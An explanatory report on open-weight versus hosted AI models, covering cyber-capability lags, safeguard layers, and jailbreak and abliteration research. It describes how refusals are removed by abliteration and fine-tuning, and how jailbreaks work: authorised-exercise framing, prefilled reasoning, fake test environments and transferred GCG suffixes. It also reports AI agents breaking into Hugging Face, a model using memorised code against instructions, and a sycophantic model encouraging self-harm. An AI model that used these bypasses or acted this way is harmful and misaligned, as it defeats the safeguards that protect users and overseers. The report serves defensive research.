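# Open-weight models and the security of hosted frontier AI systems

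## What are open-weight and hosted models, and what is there to protect?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model does. A large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of them. It converts a user's text into numbers and combines these with its weights through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Anyone with the file of weights and a comparatively short program to run it therefore has the working model. Some developers publish that file, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access to the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Models kept on the developer's servers are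 called hosted models, and are often also called closed or proprietary.

People can use a downloaded open-weight model to probe a company's hosted model, imitate it or attack the software it runs on. They can also use it for defence. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, in July 2026, and Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because hosted ones had blocked part of the work.

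### What a downloaded model allows

A user of a hosted model sends text and receives text. Someone who has the weights can also record every intermediate number the model computes, and calculate how a small change in the input would affect the answer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that some research into how models work internally needs this access and cannot be done through an API. This access also helps attackers, because trial and error through an interface is slow and the provider may be watching.

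Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on examples they choose. Developers do this to adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but the same procedure can remove safety training. Tse and colleagues write that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that even harmless training data can weaken the safety training by accident. Their account has some credibility because the Chinese developer Z.ai, which publishes its own models' weights, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. They add that some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API, which can also override its safeguards. In that case, however, the provider can see the training data and refuse the job.

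Abliteration is a quicker way to the same end. It means editing a model's weights so that the model stops refusing but keeps most of its abilities. The editor usually runs prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, finds the pattern of internal activity that marks the refusals, and alters the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, described a tool called Heretic that needs two lines of instructions and sometimes only a few minutes. At the time, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and CBS News later found more than 8,000 listings under the search term. Many of these may be variants of the same few models, so the counts are better evidence of how easy the editing has become than of how many people use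 the results. Some users have respectable reasons. Security researchers want a model that will discuss attacks, and police may want one that can simulate a terrorist plot.

A local copy of a model sends nothing back to the developer. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* listed several benefits of open weights: data stays private, users pay only for computing, and no provider can change or retire a model that a product depends on. The same properties mean that no company has a record of malicious users' requests or can cut off their access.

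*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this permanence with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year. Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing those copies.

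Hardware limits who can run and alter open-weight models. One security executive told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough to run an altered model, but this can be true only of small models. The largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to concentrate among well-resourced actors. However, a single professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which people who couldn't have made the changes themselves can then download.

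### Open weights and open source

News reports often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. *The Open Source AI Definition*, published by the Open Source Initiative, requires weights to come with the code that produced them and information about the training data. Most developers who publish weights release neither the training code nor the data, and some set conditions on how the weights can be used. Meta, for example, releases its Llama models under a restrictive licence and without the training code.

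AI models vary in how open they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, sets out seven levels of access. Outsiders cannot use models at the first level at all. People can reach models at the second level through an app, software can reach those at the third through an API, and customers can fine-tune those at the fourth through an API. At the fifth level, developers publish the weights. At the sixth, they release the model with its data and code but restrict its use, and at the seventh they release everything without restrictions.

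The step from the fourth level to the fifth matters most for security, because the weights alone are enough to run a model, alter it and remove its refusals. The missing data and code would mostly help with scrutiny, since outsiders need them to reproduce the training or fully check what went into it.

### The safeguards of a hosted service

Providers of hosted models use several layers of protection because they expect each to fail sometimes. In a September 2026 post on preparing its model GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI named three: refusals trained into the model, classifiers (separate models that screen its inputs or outputs), and later detection and disruption of misuse. Providers arrange the layers differently, but a request to a well-protected service meets them in roughly this order.

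| Safeguard | What it does in a hosted service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The provider finds out who the customer is and reserves some abilities for vetted users | Lost; a download site can ask for identification, but copies circulate elsewhere |
| Input classifier | Blocks a harmful request before the model sees it | Optional; whoever runs the model can leave it out |
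| Trained refusal | The model itself declines | Survives, but fine-tuning or abliteration removes it |
| Activation classifier | Looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal numbers as it works | Optional |
| Output classifier | Stops a harmful answer before the user receives it | Optional |
| Monitoring | The provider searches its records for patterns of abuse across many requests | Lost for local copies |
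| Account ban | Ends a misuser's access | Lost |
| Correction or withdrawal | The provider repairs, replaces or retires the model for everyone at once | Lost for existing copies |

The first row includes trusted access, a programme in which a provider gives vetted defenders a model with fewer restrictions. The provider must be able to tell customers apart, so trusted access can't work with published weights, which anyone can download. It has become more important as models have become better at hacking. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 to restrict Astra's strongest cyber abilities in this way.

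Trained refusal is the only safeguard included in the weights, and it is among the easiest to defeat. Even without editing the weights, a user can try a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, by interfering with its standing instructions and telling it that it was running in a sealed test environment. According to CBS News, the model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. A jailbreak has to be repeated because it doesn't change the weights, and on a hosted service the provider can notice it and block it for all users. Abliteration edits the weights, so nobody using the altered copy has to repeat it.

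The table omits one further protection that survives publication of the weights, because it applies to the training data rather than to requests. A developer can remove dangerous material from that data, so that stripping away the model's refusals doesn't reveal what it never learned. This works less well if the user can supply the missing information in the prompt, and Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether it can work at all for hacking, where dangerous and useful knowledge are so closely intertwined.

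Without the other layers, an open-weight model's safeguards do little to stop a determined attacker. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that they are "effectively meaningless", though that is too strong for everybody else. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in August 2025, notes that users can trivially disable filters released alongside a model. It still recommends the filters against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a starting point for companies that build products on the model. A developer that publishes weights can also run a hosted service with every layer in place, as Z.ai and DeepSeek do when they sell access to their models. Those layers protect the service, but a person who wants to avoid them can download the weights instead.

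The layers don't make a hosted model safe by themselves, either. A late 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. Since then, providers have strengthened their defences and attackers have gained better tools. The firmer advantage of hosting is that a provider can detect misuse and respond after its safeguards fail. Anthropic found that some customers had used its hosted model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. If the model had been running on other people's computers, its developer would probably never have discovered the misuse.

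### Three things to protect

The security of a hosted AI system can mean protection against different failures. One is that the model breaks its provider's rules, as when a user jailbreaks it and gets help with a crime, or when it takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. Most of the safeguards in the table exist to prevent this. An attacker who cannot inspect the hosted model can inspect an open-weight model instead, as a surrogate. The attacker develops a jailbreak on the surrogate, where no provider is watching, and then tries it on the hosted model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may find flaws in closed models this way, and *AI openness*, an article from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists the same danger among the risks of releasing weights. A defender might use the same method to find the flaws first.

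A provider also has to keep its model from being copied. The most direct way to copy it is to steal the weights, which would let the thief run the hosted model with all the freedoms of a download. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so there is a clear incentive to steal them, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was adding encryption and other protections for the weights of its more capable models. Distillation gets around these measures by training another model on the hosted model's outputs. This requires only an account and a great many questions, and it copies part of the model's ability without taking the weights.

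Open-weight models make distillation easier, because the copier can start from a capable published model rather than from scratch. Publishing weights also helps defenders less against distillation than against theft. If a thief published stolen weights, the owner could compare them directly with the originals, which would be impossible if the thief kept them behind an interface. A distilled model has its own weights, so the same comparison would not reveal the copying.

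The last concern, which predates AI, is a break-in to the computer systems behind a hosted service. These include servers, networks and a large body of software, much of it written by outsiders. An intruder may reach customer data, disrupt the service or steal the weights. The intruder usually needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a software flaw. A flaw that is exploited before a fix exists is called a zero-day, and even a company that installs every update promptly is exposed to it.

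AI models have become good at finding such flaws. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access. This is the company's own assessment, supported by a result from testing, in which the model found two zero-days and chained them together. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. A hosted model with this skill comes with classifiers and account checks, but an open-weight model would give the skill to any attacker or defender able to run it, including defenders whom a hosted service would turn away.

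One of these failures can lead to another. The break-in at Hugging Face began with models breaking rules and ended with an intrusion into another company's servers. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. Axios quotes the company as saying that, based on later testing, it believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

### Who publishes weights and who hosts

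In late 2026 the main developers of open-weight models are Chinese: Z.ai (the GLM series), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Xiaomi. Mistral, in France, is the best-known European developer. The leading hosted models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the hosted frontier in cyber skill. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some models, but host their strongest. Meta, whose Llama models did much to establish open weights, released a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. According to *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, from the newsletter aicentral, it was Meta's first closed model.

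## How close are open-weight models to hosted ones in cyber skill and safeguards?

In 2026, most testers found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best hosted models in cyber skill. This capability lag gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with the strongest hosted models before attackers get similar help from a model that no provider monitors. The gap in safeguards is wider, and time alone won't close it, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals.

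### Tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). Eighteen tasks needed a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight would normally need a specialist with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

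GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. The institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

The institute also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. It estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been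 among the strongest hosted models at hacking.

The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few network simulations. When a model stalls, it may lack a hacking skill or it may lose track of what it is doing in a long task, and the results don't show which. The network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's, with no defenders watching, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. However, the institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

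The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) arrived at a similar lag by a different method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6, four months older. CAISI used item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

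pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger would solve the same task about 91% of the time. The method lets CAISI compare models that haven't all taken the same tests, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability and that the tasks hardest for one model are also the hardest for the others.

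GLM-5.2 was level with the frontier models of February, but individual tests show how much hosted models improved over the following four months. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI awards up to 16 points per flaw, on a scale from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code on the machine. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points. Opus 4.8 earned 38.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected defenders, 57.2%. CAISI had switched off the hosted models' external safeguards so that blocked requests wouldn't lower their scores.

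### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's study

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), both models have the same 700-billion-parameter base, so the improvement probably comes from further training rather than greater size. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

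*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the American frontier. The research organisation Epoch AI found a larger gap, with the model six to seven months behind the hosted frontier on its cyber index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Since January 2026, open-weight models have lagged by an average of only four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability, so they may be further behind in hacking than in other work.

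Anthropic published the most detailed study of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. The company has a commercial interest in the result because it sells hosted models that compete with Z.ai's free one, and it was considering a stock-market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. A finding that a rival's downloadable model is dangerous also supports Anthropic's argument for restricted access and government testing. The study's figures should therefore be compared with those from other sources.

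Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. They say Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, five months earlier. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. On Anthropic's own benchmark, a model succeeds if it takes full control of the order in which a program carries out its instructions. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks and Mythos Preview in 6. Three open-weight models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none.

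Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 on isolated machines to look for unknown flaws in real software. In one session the model worked on a browser's JavaScript engine for about a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several flaws and linked them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user opened a malicious web page. The researchers also used the model to find exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for network devices. They reported the browser flaws to the browser's maintainer and were reviewing the others for disclosure.

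In another test, a researcher gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome. The model combined them into an exploit for a computer with an ARM64 processor. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of the researcher's, and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These sessions are good evidence that such exploits can be built at low cost. But professional researchers chose the targets and supervised the work, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

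Anthropic said that its capability findings broadly matched CAISI's, and the dates support this. Mythos Preview appeared in April and Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so rough equality on ExploitBench implies a lag of four to five months. CAISI's agreement is stronger evidence than Z.ai's, because Z.ai also gains when its model looks powerful. Z.ai itself claimed less on ExploitBench. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 54.4% and Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, 78.0%, although it rated the two about equal at finding flaws.

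These ExploitBench percentages aren't comparable. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while CAISI also gave credit for partial progress. Z.ai gave partial credit too, but it pooled what the model achieved on each task across three revisions, according to *GLM-5.3*, its page for the model on Hugging Face. A model that crashed V8 in one revision and read its memory in another would get credit for both. The rise from CAISI's 21.4% for GLM-5.2 to Z.ai's 54.4% for GLM-5.3 therefore overstates the improvement by an unknown amount.

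The security company Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but hosted models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code memorised in training contributed to the answer. In another test, the model reproduced memorised code even when explicitly told not to. Irregular has seen hosted models use memorised code too, so memorisation inflates scores for both kinds of model and does not necessarily change the lag between them.

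### Do 50 and 56 successes differ by more than chance?

GLM-5.3's success rate on ExploitBench was 50/410, or 12.2%, and Mythos Preview's was 56/410, or 13.7%. The difference is 1.5 percentage points. If the two models were equally good, the best estimate of their shared success rate would be 106/820, or 12.9%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such samples typically varies by chance, would then be

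√(0.129 × 0.871 × (1/410 + 1/410)) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is about 0.6 of that. Two equally good models would differ by this much or more in over half of all such comparisons, so the result gives no reason to think Mythos Preview better. It would have needed about 70 successes to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

The models could still differ in skill. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview, and a 6-point lead would mean that Mythos Preview succeeds 1.5 times as often. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 410 attempts are presumably ten at each of the 41 flaws, and ten attempts at one flaw provide less information about general skill than one attempt at each of ten flaws.

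Anthropic's own benchmark has even smaller numbers. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally good and had four successes between them in 100 tasks each, one model would get all four about one time in eight. Luck is less likely because the three other models scored zero. Still, the claim that GLM-5.3 reached a new level of ability depends more on ExploitBench, the browser exploit and CAISI's assessment than on those four successes.

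### What the models refuse

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's refusals depended on whether a request looked malicious. It sent the model 30 requests with an openly harmful purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software, first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public ones. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. Yet it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working exploit but include no stated criminal motive. Someone may therefore be able to get an exploit from GLM-5.2 without a jailbreak by describing the task neutrally.

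SaferAI, a nonprofit, also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark. This is strong evidence that the two models' safeguards differ. But an unfinished benchmark is a poor measure of Opus 4.7's cyber skill, which weakens SaferAI's other conclusion, that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind it. Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders, who would presumably have met the same refusals on the same tasks.

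Anthropic tried to bypass GLM-5.3's refusals. The model refused a plainly malicious request but complied 64% of the time when the researchers described the same work as an authorised security exercise. When they wrote the start of its reasoning for it to continue, the figure rose to 92%. An abliterated version that Anthropic made complied every time.

Abliteration reduced GLM-5.3's refusal rate from over 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests. It left the model's general scientific ability broadly intact. Tom's Hardware reports refusal rates of 6% for the altered model and 14% for an altered GLM-5.3-Flash. These figures may come from a different set of requests or be averages. Other developers published altered versions within days of the release.

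Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Part of the difference comes from hosting rather than better training, because customers can't abliterate a model without its weights. The prompt-based attacks are a fairer comparison, but Anthropic was testing its own product and chose the attacks. Other hosted models did less well when outsiders tested them. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. CAISI's findings support Anthropic's on the main point. CAISI tested no abliterated models and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model.

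GLM-5.2 performed better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. When CAISI searched automatically for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American hosted ones. Publishing the weights weakens this protection less, because whoever runs the model benefits from it and has no reason to remove it.

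### What low prices buy

The UK AI Security Institute estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could therefore buy about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An attacker can make up for a model's low success rate by running it many times. If each run has a probability *p* of success, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 71 runs, that chance is 51% for a model that succeeds in 1% of runs and 97% for one that succeeds in 5%. The average cost of a success is the price of a run divided by *p*, so DeepSeek V4-Pro would be cheaper per success than Opus if it succeeded at least 1.4% as often. GLM-5.2 would need to succeed at least 54% as often, so its price advantage on long attacks is fairly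 small.

The calculation stops working when *p* is zero. If a model can't complete a necessary step, 71 runs will probably all fail at that step, which may be what happened when GLM-5.2 stalled. The runs also aren't fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Against a real company, dozens of failed attempts would give defenders dozens of chances to notice, whereas nobody was monitoring the simulated network. Cheap repeated attempts are most useful when an attacker can test them in private, for example by building an exploit against a copy of the target's software.

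On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the institute found a larger proportional saving for GLM-5.2 and a slightly smaller one for DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Because the cheaper models already do these tasks reliably, the savings don't apply to the hardest steps of an attack.

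These figures all use developers' advertised prices for their own hosted services, where the developer can monitor customers. An attacker who wants privacy has to run the weights on other machines, which may cost quite a different amount. Tom's Hardware notes that running an abliterated GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. An attacker may therefore be unable to get both the lowest price and the greatest secrecy.

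### Why the estimates of the lag differ

| Source | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, as Kumari reports | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
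| Barry | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of tasks. The UK institute's own tests gave two different results for GLM-5.2. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6 on a narrower test, a private set of ten scenarios built from flaws the testers had found themselves. Ten scenarios are too few to overturn the larger studies, but they show that an average lag of several months can include tasks with no lag. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and put the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

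Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to hosted ones than they are, because developers can train models to do well on them and the answers may end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, finds that the gap in general AI ability is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. CAISI's results may show the same effect. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the combined cyber measure but did significantly worse on an unpublished software-engineering test that CAISI wrote.

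Test conditions can also affect the measured lag. Testers often run open-weight models through other companies' servers, and *How far behind are open models* warns that a poor installation can make such a model look weaker than it is. Raising the token limit from two million to ten million increased Lyptus Research's estimate of the length of cyber task that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete from 3.1 hours of human working time to 10.5. If two models need different numbers of tokens, changing the limit can change the lag between them. The UK institute checked for this by raising its limit to 50 million tokens on a larger set of 96 tasks, and the same hosted models remained the closest matches.

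The measured lag of open-weight models also depends on which hosted models count as the frontier. CAISI's comparison for GLM-5.3 included American models open only to vetted users, and leaving them out would shrink the lag. Including them is right for judging how much time selected defenders have, but ordinary companies couldn't use those models, so their head start was shorter.

Studies also disagree, to a lesser extent, because they use different release dates. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but planned to hold back the weights for two weeks. Selected partners could use the model before then, while attackers who wanted a private copy had to wait. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lag, so the choice of date alone can make studies that round to whole months differ.

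### Why a past lag doesn't fix the next one

A lag measured today is the time since hosted models were as good as open-weight models are now. Open-weight models may take more or less time than that to match today's hosted models, depending on how fast both kinds improve.

Hosted models improved unusually fast in early 2026. In February, the UK institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks hosted models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The institute cautioned in July that the four-month lag it had measured on short tasks didn't predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

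Z.ai's GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up on building exploits within five months, helped by training aimed at cyber skill. Other open-weight developers did not keep up. The UK institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes its ExploitBench results. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for the model, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The lag reported for "open-weight models" is therefore often the lag of the single best one, and in autumn 2026 it depended largely on Z.ai.

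A developer can also choose to limit its model's cyber skill. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November, and said it had removed cyber-related material from the training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The measures reduced the model's improvement in hacking over its predecessor but didn't eliminate it. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

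Meanwhile, the best hosted models have improved again. In December 2026 the UK institute published tests on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with automated defences and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median cost of a success was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so hosted attacks are getting cheaper as well. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody responded to alarms, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended.

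OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the earlier lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. A developer that trains its model for hacking, as Z.ai did, might do so sooner, and one that filters its training data, as Moonshot did, would probably take longer.

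## How can an open-weight model be used against a hosted model?

An attacker can use an open-weight model to develop and test a jailbreak before trying it on a hosted model, or to do the parts of a task that a hosted model would refuse. An attacker can also train the open-weight model on a hosted model's answers to give it some of the hosted model's ability. The evidence for these methods is uneven. In tests, jailbreaks made of optimised text usually fail on models other than the one the attacker built them on, but subtly altered images mislead most current hosted models. Providers say they have caught other companies training on their models' answers on a huge scale, but they can't say exactly how much those companies gained.

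### Rehearsing on a surrogate

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how much each small change to a request raises or lowers the probability that the model will start complying. The attacker can therefore tell when a failed attempt came close, whereas a user of a hosted model normally sees only the refusal.

In 2023 Zou and colleagues automated this search with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It adds a short suffix, often gibberish, to a harmful request and repeatedly changes the suffix, using the calculation to choose each change. Because the suffix is only text, an attacker can develop it on a surrogate and then paste it into any hosted chatbot.

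Suffixes sometimes transfer because developers train their models on similar text with similar methods, so the models may share weaknesses. Suffixes often fail to transfer because the search also exploits peculiarities of the surrogate. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence, found a similar problem when it tried suffixes on new requests to the same model. Suffixes that the search had scored as failures worked on 71% of the other requests, more often than suffixes it had scored as successes. The likely explanation is overfitting, in which a suffix that fits one request more closely depends less on any general weakness. Suffixes probably overfit to the surrogate in the same way. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that transfer depends on the target model, the request and the suffix, so a single success rate is a poor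 guide to the next case.

Suffixes have transferred poorly in recent tests. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) developed suffixes on a very small Qwen model, where the suffixes succeeded on 99% of 200 harmful requests. The success rate on a larger, newer Qwen model was 15%. That rate rose quickly with computing time on the surrogate and then levelled off, so more computing time would have helped the attacker little. The test was easier than a real attack because the target was an open-weight model standing in for a hosted one, with no classifiers or provider monitoring. However, a larger surrogate might have produced better suffixes.

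In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried an attack designed for transfer on three hosted models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini. Between 1% and 22% of attempts succeeded. Suffixes made with Llama 3 as the surrogate had an average success rate of 15% across the three targets, compared with 2% for those made with Vicuna, an older open-weight model. All three targets are older or smaller than the models providers sold as their best in 2026, so these rates may not hold for current models.

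Du and colleagues also report that suffixes barely transfer between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. Suffixes that worked well on three open-weight models scored zero on the fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuning was itself a defence against suffixes. It trained the models to steer an attacker's search towards marked words that either don't work or identify the attack. The result therefore shows that this defence stops suffixes from the original model, but not whether ordinary fine-tuning would. If it did, a company that built its service on a published model could protect it from these suffixes by training it a little further.

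Du and colleagues also count successes in a way that makes their defence look more effective. They treat a jailbreak as a failure if the suffix contains one of the marked words, because the provider could trace it. In their main test, 124 jailbreaks produced harmful answers, and 109 of them were traceable. If each of the five attacks was tried once on each of 100 requests for each of three models, about 8% of attempts produced harmful answers, compared with the reported success rate of 1%.

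### How providers can block transferred text

A provider can place classifiers around its model. In the same study, the five attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average without any defence. GuardReasoner and WildGuard each cut this to between 0% and 1%, while Llama Guard left it at about 25%. But WildGuard added about two seconds to each request, and GuardReasoner added more than ten. Providers can also change the model itself. Training with *AnchorRep* reduced the success rate of suffixes on new requests from 51% to 2%.

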